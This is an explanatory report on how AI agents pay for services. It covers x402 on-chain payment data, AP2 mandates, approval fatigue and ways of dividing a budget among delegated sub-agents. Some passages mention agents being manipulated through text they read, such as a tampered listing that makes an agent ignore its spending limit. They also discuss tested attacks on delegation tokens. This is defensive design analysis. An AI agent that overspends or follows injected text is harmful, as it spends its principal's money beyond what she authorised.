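In Chainalysis's analysis of how people fund the wallets, Grigera Naón reports that in late 2025 the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, the gap had shrunk to 18 minutes. About 90% of qualifying wallets received more money within 30 days. She takes this as a sign that developers now use agents for continuing work, but wallets run to inflate the count would show much the same pattern. In Ling and colleagues' data, wallets in the fictitious and internal tiers were the most persistent, with only about 2% active on a single day, compared with 73% of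 all payers.

Payers outside the clusters who bought catalogue services were much busier at some hours of the day than at others, while payers in the clusters were almost equally active at all hours. This daily rhythm suggests that people start many of the purchases from catalogue services, even if software completes them.

### What the money buys

The ledger doesn't record what a payment was for. Analysts infer it from the seller's address, so their breakdowns cover only sellers they can identify. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of the Chainalysis report, lists calls to AI models as the largest category, followed by data and search. Agents also buy market data and security audits of code, with the audits coming mainly from one service, AgentLISA. Two of the three purchases behind Dana's report, the records and the model calls, are therefore typical.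 FintecDaily mentions hourly computing time as an example of a larger purchase, but gives no share for it.

These categories may describe what a few operators sell more than what independent buyers want. If Chainalysis classified all the payments on Base, most of them stayed inside clusters.

Hodge found that what people spent money on through Base changed from month to month. In late 2025, much of the money went into speculation, alongside a burst of payments to one AI service. FintecDaily attributes a large part of the early growth to PING, a joke cryptocurrency that people could create only by paying through x402. A single payment contract dominated the first half of 2026. Payments to AI services picked up again in mid-2026 through a router, a service that stands between buyers and sellers and may hide which seller a buyer chose.

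Most payments are small, but larger ones make up most of the value. More than 87% of the payments in Chainalysis's October count were for less than 10 cents. In an earlier Chainalysis count, reported by Roy in *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, payments above $1 made up 95% of the value.

### Purchases and chains that the counts miss

None of these totals includes what agents buy through cloud accounts, API keys or ordinary cards. If Dana's compute agent pays for its five hours with a virtual card, the $12.50 never appears on a blockchain. A company that already has accounts with its suppliers has little reason to use x402, so the uncounted purchases could easily be worth more than everything in the table.

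The counts also miss individual purchases within an MPP session, as Dune's documentation for a dataset of agent payments confirms. But MPP was still small when Visa and Artemis measured it, handling about $25,000 in 115,000 transactions during its first weeks in spring 2026.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many agents stand between a payment and a person. Visa mentions "chains of agents paying other agents" but doesn't estimate how common or long they are.

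The closest available measure of this comes from Ling and colleagues, who analyzed where money goes after a payment. They found that 20.4% of settlements ended at recipients that never made an x402 payment themselves. The other 79.6% did not necessarily belong to longer chains, because a recipient counts as paying onward even if it only paid itself or once made an unrelated purchase.

The researchers also looked for groups of wallets in which money could travel from any member to any other, and found almost none. They conclude that money flows from payers to hubs and stops there. But this test detects only loops, so it would miss even a large number of supply chains like Dana's, where money goes from her data agent to the data firm and on to the model company without returning.

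Delegation chains are even harder to see. Dana's main agent may allot $30 to the data agent by changing a limit in its software, which leaves no trace on the ledger. If it sends the money to a separate wallet instead, the transfer looks like any other deposit, so an analyst can't tell whether a person or an agent made it.

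## Where a person authorises the spending

A payment ledger doesn't show whether a person approved a purchase, so that evidence has to come from the point where they gave consent. The person could approve every purchase, approve a budget for the task, sign standing rules that apply to many tasks, or only put money in a wallet. How much their consent covers depends on what they knew when they gave it.

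| What Dana does | What she knows | What her consent can fairly cover |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a purchase | The seller, the goods and the price | That purchase |
| Approves a task budget | The task and the $50 ceiling | Purchases that the report reasonably needs, up to $50 in total |
| Signs standing rules | The permitted sellers or goods, the limits and the expiry date | Purchases that fit the rules and serve their evident purpose |
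| Funds a wallet | The amount in the wallet | The risk of losing that amount, but no particular purchase |

In the running example, Dana approved a task budget and let the agent choose the supplier, so she can hardly object that she had never heard of the data firm. If the agent bought records about the wrong country, that purchase would still fall outside her consent. A purchase at twice the going price is harder to judge because it fits the task and the budget. Whether she consented to it depends on how much care she could expect the agent to take.

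As a standing rule ages, it becomes weaker evidence that the person wanted a particular purchase. Suppose Dana signs a rule in January that lets her agents rent up to $15 of computing time a day. If an agent rents a computer in June, the rule shows that she permitted this kind of rental, but not that she wanted this one. An auditor also needs a record of the task that led to the rental.

A deposit into a wallet shows only who supplied the money. If a team's agents all draw on the same wallet, the deposit doesn't show who gave any agent its task.

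Products often combine these forms of consent. A principal who uses Mastercard's service sees a plan before she consents, so her consent is better informed than that of a developer who uses the AWS service and consents only to a sum.

### Approving 1,000 payments

If Dana took 10 seconds to approve each of the 1,000 payments for records, she would spend 2.8 hours approving $20 of purchases. At $30 an hour, each approval would cost about 8 cents of her time, four times the price of a record. Approving the $12.50 computer rental would also take 8 cents of her time, but that would add less than 1% to its cost. Individual approval is therefore practical for the rental but not for the records.

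The 1,000 approvals would also give Dana little control. The seller and the price are the same each time, and she would have to decide before seeing the record, so she couldn't reject a bad one. She would learn more by approving the seller and price once, then checking the first few records before the agent buys the rest.

People also tend to stop reading repeated requests, which is known as approval fatigue. The best evidence comes from other areas of computing. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied the screen that Android phones then showed before each installation, listing the app's permissions. They surveyed 308 users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions, and 3% of the survey respondents could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant.

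People do heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in web browsers. Users ignored about 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates, but a third of Firefox's. They ignored at most a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in either browser. Repetition may explain part of the gap in certificate warnings, because Firefox could save a user's decision about a certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again.

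Neither study tested payments, and people may read more carefully when spending their own money. But Dana has little reason to when each payment is two cents. A log of 1,000 approvals would show that she authorised every payment, though it would be poor evidence that she had considered any of them.

### AP2's roles and mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a person's consent in signed documents that sellers and payment companies can check. In April 2026, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association, and released version 0.2, which added support for payments made while the user is absent. Version 0.2 was still the latest in late August.

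AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* divides the work among five roles. If Dana's compute agent rents its five hours by card, the roles could look like this:

| Role | Task | In the rental |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the goods, puts the order together and makes the purchase | Dana's compute agent |
| Merchant | Signs the order and checks that the agent may buy these goods | The computing company |
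| Credential provider | Releases payment details for an approved payment | Dana's digital wallet |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment and checks that it belongs to this order | The computing company's card processor |
| Trusted surface | Shows Dana what she is approving and obtains her consent | A screen in her wallet app |

One company can fill several of these roles. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent attackers from manipulating agents through the text they read, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires that the trusted surface not rely on a language model.

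The shopping agent still drafts what the trusted surface displays. If the compute agent misunderstood Dana and drafted a request for 50 hours, the screen would show 50 hours, and she would have to notice the mistake. The protection depends on how carefully she reads, so approval fatigue can weaken it too.

An AP2 mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may buy, at what cost and until when. AP2 splits this content between two documents. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment, and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. The payment companies can therefore process the payment without seeing what Dana bought.

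Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate approves one finished order. An open mandate sets conditions for an order that doesn't exist yet and names one agent's public key, so only that agent can use it. Older descriptions of AP2 use the names "Intent Mandate" and "Cart Mandate", which version 0.2 dropped.

### The rental with Dana present

If Dana is available to approve the order, the purchase takes seven steps:

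1. The compute agent agrees an order with the computing company, which signs it: five hours for $12.50.
2. The agent asks Dana's wallet which payment methods are available and picks a card.
3. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and sends both to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface shows Dana the order. She approves it, for example with her fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates. Each contains a digest of the signed order, which ties the two together.
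5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the computing company. The company compares the mandate with its current order and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order. The agent then receives signed receipts from the processor and the company.

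Dana's approval covers exactly this order. If the company raised the price to $14 after step 4, the digest would no longer match, and she would have to approve a new order.

### The same rental with Dana away

If Dana wants to leave, she signs two open mandates at the start. The trusted surface shows her the conditions and she approves them in the same way. AP2 defines ten types of condition, or constraint, two for checkout mandates and eight for payment mandates:

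| Constraint | What it limits | For the rental |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants (checkout) | Where the agent may order | Two computing companies |
| Line items (checkout) | Acceptable products and their quantities | Five hours on either of two machines |
| Amount range | The size of the payment | At most $15 |
| Allowed payees | Who may receive the money | The same two companies |
| Allowed payment instruments | Cards or accounts | Dana's virtual card |
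| Allowed payment initiation providers | Firms that may start the payment on her behalf | Not needed |
| Execution date | When the payment may take place | Today |
| Reference | Which open checkout mandate the payment belongs to | The mandate for this rental |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the payment mandate | Not needed |
| Budget | The total over repeated payments | Not needed |

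When the compute agent has a signed order, it drafts the closed mandates, signs them with its own key, and presents them with Dana's open mandates. The computing company checks the order against the checkout constraints, and the wallet checks the payment against the payment constraints. Each sees only the constraints it needs. If either can't tell whether its constraints are met, it can refuse and ask for Dana's direct approval.

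An auditor can then trace the purchase from the order to the agent's key, and from the key to the open mandate that named it. But the open mandate shows only that Dana accepted any order that met her conditions. She didn't choose between the two companies, and she may never have seen the $12.50 price.

None of the ten constraints limits what a purchase is used for. Dana can limit the product, the seller and the sum, but she can't require that the computer be used only for her report. AP2 lets developers define new types of constraint, but a company has to treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed. A new type therefore works only where the companies that check it have added support.

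An old mandate is risky because the agent can still use it after Dana has forgotten the task. AP2 therefore recommends the shortest expiry that leaves time to finish the task, and its sample mandates last one hour.

### The agent's supplier can sign for the user

Under AP2, the key that signs in Dana's name doesn't have to be hers. A bank or another issuer can give her a digital credential in advance, and her wallet then signs with the key attached to it. Alternatively, the company that supplies the agent can show her the mandate in its app and sign with its own key. According to AP2's specification page, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, sellers and payment companies can accept the supplier's signature if the supplier is on their "trust list of Agent Providers". The sample open mandates in the documentation carry a supplier's key.

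In this arrangement the supplier signs the mandate, so the mandate proves only that the supplier vouched for Dana's approval. It would look the same if the supplier's software had malfunctioned and signed it without asking her. AP2 requires suppliers to prevent the agent from reaching the key or using it without the trusted surface, but a seller can't tell from the mandate whether the supplier has complied.

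This weakens one of AP2's central promises, "non-repudiable proof of intent from the user". When the supplier signs, the proof is only as reliable as the supplier's account. To establish that Dana approved the rental, an investigator also needs the supplier's login and approval records. The supplier has an interest in what those records show, because it may be to blame if the agent bought the wrong thing.

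When Dana's bank issues the credential, her wallet signs with her own key, and the bank, which didn't build the agent, vouches for that key. This is stronger evidence, but it also depends on trust, because sellers rely on the bank to ensure that the wallet signs only after she consents. AP2 also lets the agent's supplier issue the credential, in which case no independent party vouches for the key.

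### AP2 and the 1,000 data calls

AP2 suits the computer rental better than the metered purchase of records. Suppose Dana signs an open checkout mandate for 1,000 records, and her data agent tries to buy them one at a time. The data firm has to refuse the first order, because an order must contain exactly the quantity in the mandate. According to the documentation, an agent can't split an open checkout mandate across several checkouts.

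Dana could instead sign an open mandate for a single record, but it would work only once. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection receipt for the previous one. This rule is meant to stop an agent from using one approval for several orders, but a metered purchase requires the agent to do that.

A reusable payment mandate doesn't help Dana while the checkout mandate works only once, because each open payment mandate has to refer to an open checkout mandate. Such a payment mandate could allow payments on demand, with a maximum of 1,000 payments and a budget of $20. But the ban on reuse also mentions payment mandates, which is hard to reconcile with a constraint meant to permit reuse.

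Even if AP2 resolved this conflict, the budget constraint would have two practical problems. The first is that AP2's units are inconsistent. It gives payment amounts in whole cents, so $0.02 is 2, but its sample budget is "1000.00" in US dollars. If Dana's software wrote her $20 budget as 20 and the wallet counted in cents, the wallet would stop the agent after ten records. The second is that somebody has to keep a running total. FARIGATE, a commercial product that checks mandates, records budget and recurrence constraints but does not yet enforce them across payments, according to its documentation.

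If amounts must be in whole cents, the data firm's selling agent also can't buy model calls one at a time at $0.012. It would have to buy them in groups of five for 6 cents.

Dana has three ways around these limits:

- **One order.** The data agent buys all 1,000 records in a single $20 checkout. This fits AP2 well, but the agent can no longer stop after three bad records.
- **A separate pair of mandates for each record.** AP2 allows a single approval request to contain several mandates, so Dana might not have to approve each one. But every purchase involves a signed order, two closed mandates and two receipts, which makes 5,000 signed documents for $20 of data.
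- **Credit with the seller.** Dana approves the purchase of $20 of credit, and the data agent draws on it through a prepaid account or a payment session. The agent can stop early, but the AP2 records end with the purchase of the credit.

The credit is the best fit if the firm refunds what the agent doesn't use.

A more basic problem is that when Dana hands over the task, she doesn't yet know which data firm her agent will buy from. The line-item constraint lists product identifiers and the merchant constraint lists sellers by name, so she can't fill in either for a firm that hasn't been found. If she leaves both out, her mandate is little more than a spending limit. AP2's most precise controls are therefore least useful when an agent has to find a supplier the user didn't anticipate, which is also when letting it pay is most valuable.

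The data agent can get around this by finding the firm first and then asking Dana to approve one $20 order. That takes her 10 seconds, and she sees the seller, the product and the price. AP2 also lets a seller require this confirmation, for instance when a mandate doesn't name a specific product. Asking for approval works only if Dana is available, and the data agent has to wait until she answers.

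Dana gave the task to her main agent, but her data agent makes the purchase. Version 0.2 does not cover transferring a mandate between agents, so Dana has to sign a mandate for the data agent's key herself unless her software adds its own way to transfer one.

### Asking a person above a set amount

A company can avoid most approvals by letting agents make small payments themselves and sending only larger ones to a person. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) illustrate this approach with an example in *Provable Authority* but do not test it. They are executives of ChainIT, which sells the system they describe.

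Jane, the finance director of Acme, can approve vendor payments of up to $100,000 each, but any payment above $25,000 also needs a second approver. She lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month.

The agent receives an invoice for $3,800 from an established vendor. The system checks the vendor, the amount and the agent's current authority, and sets aside $3,800 of the monthly limit. It then issues a single-use credential valid only for this payment. No person sees the invoice before the agent pays it. Jane consented earlier, when she chose the vendors and set the limits.

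The agent later proposes a payment of $50,000 to a new vendor. Both the amount and the vendor are outside its authority, so the system asks Jane and a second approver for approval. It computes a digest from the payment details, including the amount and the destination account, and both people approve that digest. If somebody then changes the account number, the digest changes and the approvals no longer apply. After both people approve, the system checks the company's rules again before issuing the credential.

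This approval doesn't raise the agent's own limits. If an approved vendor sent a $6,000 invoice the next day, the agent would need Jane's approval again, but not the second approver's.

A vendor can avoid the $5,000 limit on single payments by splitting a $12,000 order into three $4,000 invoices. The monthly limit prevents this only when the total reaches $25,000. Jane has therefore agreed to let the agent spend up to $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year, without asking anyone. A principal who considers only the single-payment limit could easily underestimate how much she has approved.

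Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't protect an authorised person who has been deceived about an invoice. If Jane wrongly believes that the new vendor is genuine, her approval and the second approver's will still be valid, and the $50,000 will go to a fraudster. The threshold helps only if the people who approve payments above it have the time and information to judge them. It does reduce the number of requests, so each one should be more likely to get their attention.

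Dana's payments for records would never reach a per-payment threshold, because each is only two cents. A rule for metered purchases has to use another trigger, such as a new seller, a price change or the running total. If the data agent asked Dana once when it found the data firm and again after spending $10 there, the two approvals would take her 20 seconds. The second request would come after 500 records, when she could judge their quality.

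### Standards work at FIDO and EMVCo

On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), which develops passkeys and other replacements for passwords, announced that two of its working groups would write standards for AI agents. One group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, covers how people log in and pass authority to agents. The other, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, covers payments. One of the goals listed in the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* is a way for agents to sign in without holding the user's raw credentials.

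The payments group is starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a framework Mastercard developed with Google. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines how the parties express and share consent, while Verifiable Intent defines the evidence that proves it. Verifiable Intent links the user to a cryptographic key, often one that her device protects, and records the limits she set. If the final standard requires the user's own key, it could narrow the gap AP2 leaves when an agent's supplier signs for her.

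Card companies are working on a related problem through EMVCo, which manages the EMV specifications for payment cards and has published a draft framework for card payments by agents for comment. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would give the parties to a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorised. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today.

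In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, still described its main goals as work to be done, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He names three requirements: a verifiable identity for each agent, limits set by a person, and a way to trace every action to a person who can withdraw the authority at any time. AP2 v0.2 covers the limits in most detail and leaves the identification of agents to other protocols. For withdrawal, it relies mainly on short expiry times and a recommendation that the shopping agent give users a way to manage active mandates. That puts the controls in the agent itself, which is awkward if Dana no longer trusts it.

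## Passing a budget from one agent to the next

Dana gives her $50 to the main agent, but the data agent and the compute agent do the buying. The main agent therefore has to pass some of her authority on to them, and whoever releases the money has to know how much each may spend.

### Whose authority a sub-agent uses

The simplest arrangement lets each sub-agent do everything its principal can. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, notes that this violates least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. Suppose Dana's wallet holds $500 and the main agent gives the data agent the wallet's key for a task with a $30 budget. All $500 is then at risk, because the $30 limit appears only in the data agent's instructions, and a bug or a manipulated listing can make the agent ignore it.

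In the opposite arrangement, the sub-agent receives no authority from Dana and acts only under its own identity and permissions. Tallam notes that these may not be enough to finish the task. The data agent may have no money of its own, or the report may need a database that only Dana's account can open.

A sub-agent with broad permissions of its own can become a "confused deputy", a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose Dana's employer runs one data agent for the whole staff, with a $2,000 account at the data firm. Dana's main agent is allowed to spend only $30 but asks the data agent for $200 worth of records. The firm checks the data agent's account, finds enough money and delivers. Nobody compares the order with Dana's limit, because the order identifies only the data agent.

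A system can also broaden authority by accident. Tallam describes a business AI platform where users worked in separate workspaces. When the software failed to tie a session to its workspace, it silently let the user continue without any workspace limits on access. The engineers fixed this by making the request fail instead. This is only one case, but a payment system could make the same mistake by letting a sub-agent spend from the principal's whole wallet when it can't find the sub-agent's limit.

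Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose checking both the agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited for every action. An order for records would then identify the data agent and show that it may spend up to $30 on Dana's behalf. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that few documented deployments reliably trace each action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let the person contest it afterwards.

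### Attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that an agent may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. If Sᵢ is the scope of the agent at position i in a delegation chain, meaning the set of actions it may take, the rule is

Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ for every hop.

The last agent's scope therefore lies within the first agent's, however long the chain is. If Dana allows her main agent to deal only with data sellers and computing companies, no agent further down the chain can gain permission to buy advertising.

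A scope usually has several parts. *Bounded Agents* writes it as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data and X the combinations of actions that the agent must not carry out together. The system works out a sub-agent's scope by combining its parent's scope with the scope of its role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

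The sub-agent may do only what both its own role and the main agent's scope permit, and it must follow the prohibitions in both. For example, if the data agent's role covers data sellers and image libraries, but the main agent may use only data sellers and computing companies, the data agent may use only data sellers.

Other designs extend the rule to purposes and conditions. *DelegateGuard* (2026) requires the purpose of a sub-agent's grant to fall within the purpose of its parent's grant. *Mandato* (2026), which applies attenuation to signed mandates, lets an agent add conditions, such as permitted hours, but not remove existing ones. If the principal required a person to confirm an action, no agent further down the chain can make that action automatic.

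Designs also differ in what happens when an agent tries to pass on more than it has. The formula in *Bounded Agents* trims the excess. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions as they run, treats the request as malformed, and *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that create other agents, refuses it. Refusal seems safer for budgets. If the data agent tried to pass on $40 from its $30 budget, trimming would create a $30 grant that nobody had chosen, while refusal would expose the error.

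### How a $50 limit becomes $450

Attenuation does not cap total spending. Suppose the main agent copies Dana's $50 limit to three sub-agents, and each of them copies it to three more. Every copy is allowed, because no agent's limit is higher than that of the agent that delegated to it. But the last nine agents can now spend $450 between them. If the main agent and the three sub-agents also spend up to their limits, the total is $650.

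Lowering the limit at each hop helps only if it falls fast enough. If every agent passes on half its limit, the last nine have $12.50 each, or $112.50 together. In general, if each agent hires k others and gives each of them a fraction r of its own limit B, the last agents after d rounds of hiring can spend

B × (k × r)ᵈ

If an agent with a spending limit of B hires k others and gives each the same fraction r of that limit, their combined limits stay within B only if k × r is at most 1. An agent that hires three others can therefore give each at most a third of its limit, and less if it also buys anything itself.

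The problem arises because spending money uses it up, while using a permission doesn't. Two agents can both have permission to buy from the data firm without conflict, but they can't both spend the same dollar. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, call the two properties orthogonal, meaning a system can have either without the other.

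*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) gives a rule for agents that write software. An agent's own spending plus the budgets it hands out must not exceed its budget. Dana's main agent follows this rule, because $5 + $30 + $15 = $50. The copied limits break it, because three budgets of $50 add up to $150.

The proof that this rule limits spending across the whole tree assumes that every agent stops at its own limit. It starts with the agents that have no sub-agents, each of which spends at most its own budget. A parent's own spending plus the budgets it hands out must fit within its budget, so the parent and its sub-agents together can't exceed that budget. The same argument applies at each level up to the main agent. The system can check the sums before any agent starts work.

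### Dividing, counting or forbidding

The sum rule amounts to dividing the budget in advance. *Agent Contracts* (2026) reports a test in which three software agents, a researcher, an analyst and a report writer, worked through 50 topics. The budgets handed out never added up to more than the total, but one agent allotted 40,000 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, used 56,000 before the system stopped it.

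The overshoot happened because dividing a budget is separate from enforcing it. Zhu and Wang note that the monitor in *Agent Contracts* checks between actions, so a single action can exceed the budget before anyone knows its cost. A wallet can avoid this when prices are fixed, because it can compare a price of $0.02 with the remaining money before it signs. With "up-to" pricing, it would have to set aside the maximum price first.

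Dividing the budget can also leave money with an agent that doesn't need it. Suppose the records cost $36 instead of $20. With $12.50 of computing time, the whole job would cost $48.50, which is within Dana's $50 budget. But the data agent has only $30 and the main agent can add only $5, so they are $1 short, while the compute agent has $2.50 it won't spend. The problem gets worse with more agents. If the $50 were split evenly among nine agents, each would get about $5.55, and none could afford either the records or the computing time.

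*L3M* reduces this waste by treating a sub-agent's budget as a loan. A parent agent can't lend more than it has left, and when the sub-agent finishes, the parent gets back whatever wasn't spent. In the original example, the data agent would return $10 and the compute agent $2.50. Added to the $5 the main agent still had, that makes $17.50.

A programming language can enforce part of this. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, describes a budget object in the language Rust that a program can split but not copy. When the main agent hands over $30, it can no longer spend that $30 itself, and the compiler rejects a program that tries to use the same budget twice. This protection applies only within the program, so it can't bind a sub-agent on another company's server. Even within the program, any code with access to the function that creates budgets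 can make a new one.

The alternative to dividing the budget is to have all the agents draw on one $50 account. No money sits unused with one agent while another needs it, and nine agents with copied limits can still spend only $50 between them. But the system has to check the balance and deduct the payment in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if $20 is left and two agents check the balance before either pays, each will conclude that it can spend $20.

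Every agent also has to be able to reach the account. Zhu and Wang prove that if a network failure splits the agents into two groups, neither group can safely spend the last shared dollar, because it can't know whether the other group already has. Agents can keep working through the failure only with money the system had already allotted to them alone. A shared total also lets one careless agent use up everybody's money. Dana could combine the two methods by setting a $50 limit on the shared account and a $30 limit on what the data agent may draw from it.

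A third remedy is to ban further delegation. In Blackburn and colleagues' example, Jane's purchasing agent may not pass its authority to another agent. Barring the three sub-agents from delegating would remove the nine agents below them, but the three could still spend $150 if each held a copy of the $50 limit. To keep the total at $50 by this method alone, Dana would have to bar the main agent from delegating, which would mean giving up the specialist agents.

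A ban on delegation can't stop an agent from sharing what it legitimately obtains. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) discusses owners who let other companies' agents use their data. An owner can cap what a sub-agent may obtain from the access system, but not what the sub-agent learns from its parent. Similarly, a data agent barred from delegating can still accept another agent's requests and pay for them itself. The payment record would then name only the data agent.

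| Remedy | Most that the sub-agents can spend | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None: everyone gets a copy of the $50 limit | $450 by the last nine alone | Dana's limit means little |
| Budget divided in advance | $50 | Money can get stuck with an agent that doesn't need it |
| Shared running total | $50 | Every payment depends on reaching one account |
| Ban on delegation below the first three sub-agents | $150 if each holds a copy of the limit | No further specialists, and agents can still buy for others |

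### Payments that complete after a refund

Even a correctly divided budget can be overspent when nobody knows whether a payment went through. Suppose the compute agent submits its $12.50 payment and the reply gets lost. The main agent waits, assumes the payment failed, and moves the $15 to a new compute agent, which rents a computer elsewhere for $12.50. Then the first payment completes. Dana has paid $25 out of a $15 allotment, although the budgets added up at every step.

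Zhu and Wang point out that waiting longer doesn't solve this, because a delayed payment and a failed one look the same until proof arrives. In their design, the system reserves the money before the agent sends the payment. It releases the reservation only when the payment system proves that the payment hasn't happened and no longer can. If no proof arrives, the system can write the money off, but no agent may spend it again.

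An x402 payment should be able to supply this proof, because the signed authorisation expires after about a minute. If the blockchain shows no transfer once the authorisation has expired, the main agent can safely reuse the $12.50.

Surapani and colleagues note that delegation among agents can merge as well as branch. If the data agent and the compute agent both direct a formatting agent to the same $5 held by the main agent, the formatting agent has $5 to spend, not $10. Zhu and Wang's system lets an agent combine two amounts only if they come from separate parts of the original budget.

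These guarantees hold only if every payment passes through the system's gateway. An agent that has a card number can bypass the gateway. Zhu and Wang checked the design with formal models of limited size and with experiments in which they made two processes crash at awkward moments, but did not test it in commercial use.

### What a seller can check at the third hop

Now suppose the data agent hires a cleaning agent to correct the addresses in the records and gives it $4 of its remaining $10. The delegation chain is ⟨Dana, main agent, data agent, cleaning agent⟩. The cleaning agent orders $4 worth of calls from an address-checking service, which needs to check whether the agent may spend Dana's money. Several mechanisms could do part of this check.

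**OAuth token exchange.** OAuth is a common standard for letting an application use part of somebody's account without the password. An authorisation server issues the application an access token, a piece of data that lists what the application may do. In a token exchange, an agent presents its access token and gets a new one for the next step in the chain. According to *Bounded Agents*, the new token can contain nested "act" entries that list the parties in the chain, and a "may_act" entry can restrict who may act for whom. The nested entries exist to record the original chain, so Prakash (2026) goes too far in *AIP*, a proposed identity protocol for agents, by claiming that the exchange leaves no record of it.

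The address service could therefore learn from the token that the cleaning agent acts for Dana through two other agents. But it would be relying on the authorisation server to describe the chain correctly, and the exchange doesn't automatically narrow the token's scope at each hop. Ibrahim and Li add that a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, and that recursive delegation needs several nested tokens. A seller in another organisation needs an existing arrangement to trust Dana's server, which makes OAuth awkward for suppliers that an agent discovers during a task.

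A **capability token** contains a permission that its holder can narrow and pass on without asking the issuer. An early form is the macaroon, which *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes as a chain of added restrictions. The data agent could take a macaroon that allows $30 of purchases from data sellers, add "at most $4" and "address checks only", and pass it to the cleaning agent. The cleaning agent could then add more restrictions but not remove these.

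A macaroon uses an HMAC, a short code computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone who has the key can recompute the code to check whether the message has changed. They can also use the key to create valid codes, so every service that can check a macaroon can also forge one, as Prakash points out. Dana is unlikely to want an address service she has never heard of to have that power.

Biscuit, a later format, replaces the shared secret with digital signatures, which a seller can check but not produce. In Prakash's protocol, which builds on Biscuit, each agent signs a block that names the next agent, narrows its permissions and gives the reason for the delegation. In his three-hop example, an orchestrating agent can spend up to $5.00, a research agent up to $0.50 and a short-lived helper up to $0.10. The helper then reports that it spent $0.03.

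A system can check such a chain by working backwards from the last agent to the root, as *AGENTCAP* does. At each hop it verifies the signature, compares the permissions with the parent's and checks that nobody has withdrawn them. Checking only the last token isn't enough, because a valid signature from the data agent doesn't prove that the agent had the authority it passed on.

Prakash tested six kinds of attack 100 times each, and his system rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds but missed chains that were too long and delegations without a stated reason. Because the attempts repeated six constructions, they are weak evidence of how the system handles attacks that Prakash didn't think of. None of them copied a valid budget to several sub-agents, which his protocol would allow because it limits each token's budget separately and doesn't keep a running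 balance. The verifier checks that the declared budget isn't negative, and the software running the agents has to add up what they spend.

Each hop adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. Verifying the signatures on a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond, so the address service could check the whole chain before every call.

*AI Identity* found that no protocol proves which human authorised an agent's action at the third or fourth hop. Tokens like these partly solve that problem, because they can prove which keys signed each delegation and what limits each signer set. But in Prakash's walkthrough, the first signature comes from "the human's system", so that signature doesn't prove that the human approved. The same is true of an AP2 mandate that the agent's supplier signs.

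**Delegation by smart contract.** The rules can also be written into a smart contract that controls the money. In an example from the wallet company MetaMask's developer documentation, *Delegation*, Alice lets Bob spend 100 USDC of her money, and Bob lets Carol spend 50 of it. The USDC stays in Alice's account until somebody uses the delegation. The contract then checks the signatures and the chain of authority, and applies the limits of every delegation in the chain.

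Dana's chain would contain limits of $50, $30 and $4, and the contract would apply all three to the cleaning agent's payment. If the rule for the $50 limit keeps a running total, it also solves the copying problem. Nine agents could each hold a $50 delegation, but all their payments would count towards Dana's total, and the contract would reject any payment that took that total above $50.

This protection depends on how the developer sets up the limits. MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers* warns that a delegation without limits has "infinite and unbounded authority". MetaMask also allows "open" delegations that name no recipient, so anyone can use them. The contract controls only the money in accounts that support it, so it can't count the $12.50 if the compute agent pays with a virtual card.

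Many of these systems also limit the length of a delegation chain. In *DelegateGuard*, every grant has a depth number that must decrease with each delegation, and an agent whose number is zero can't delegate. Prakash's default maximum is three delegations after the first grant.

Vauban Research's *x402 Delegation Binding for Agentic HTTP Pipelines* (2026) combines depth limits with spending caps. It is an individual draft that expires on 26 November 2026 and has not been adopted as part of x402. Each grant has a cap per payment, a cap per period and a maximum chain length. In the draft's example, an agent may spend up to $0.50 at a time and $10 a day. The default chain length is 1, which means the recipient may not delegate. For the cleaning agent to take part, Dana's grant to the main agent would need a length of 3, the main agent's grant to the data agent a length of 2, and the data agent's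 grant to the cleaning agent a length of 1.

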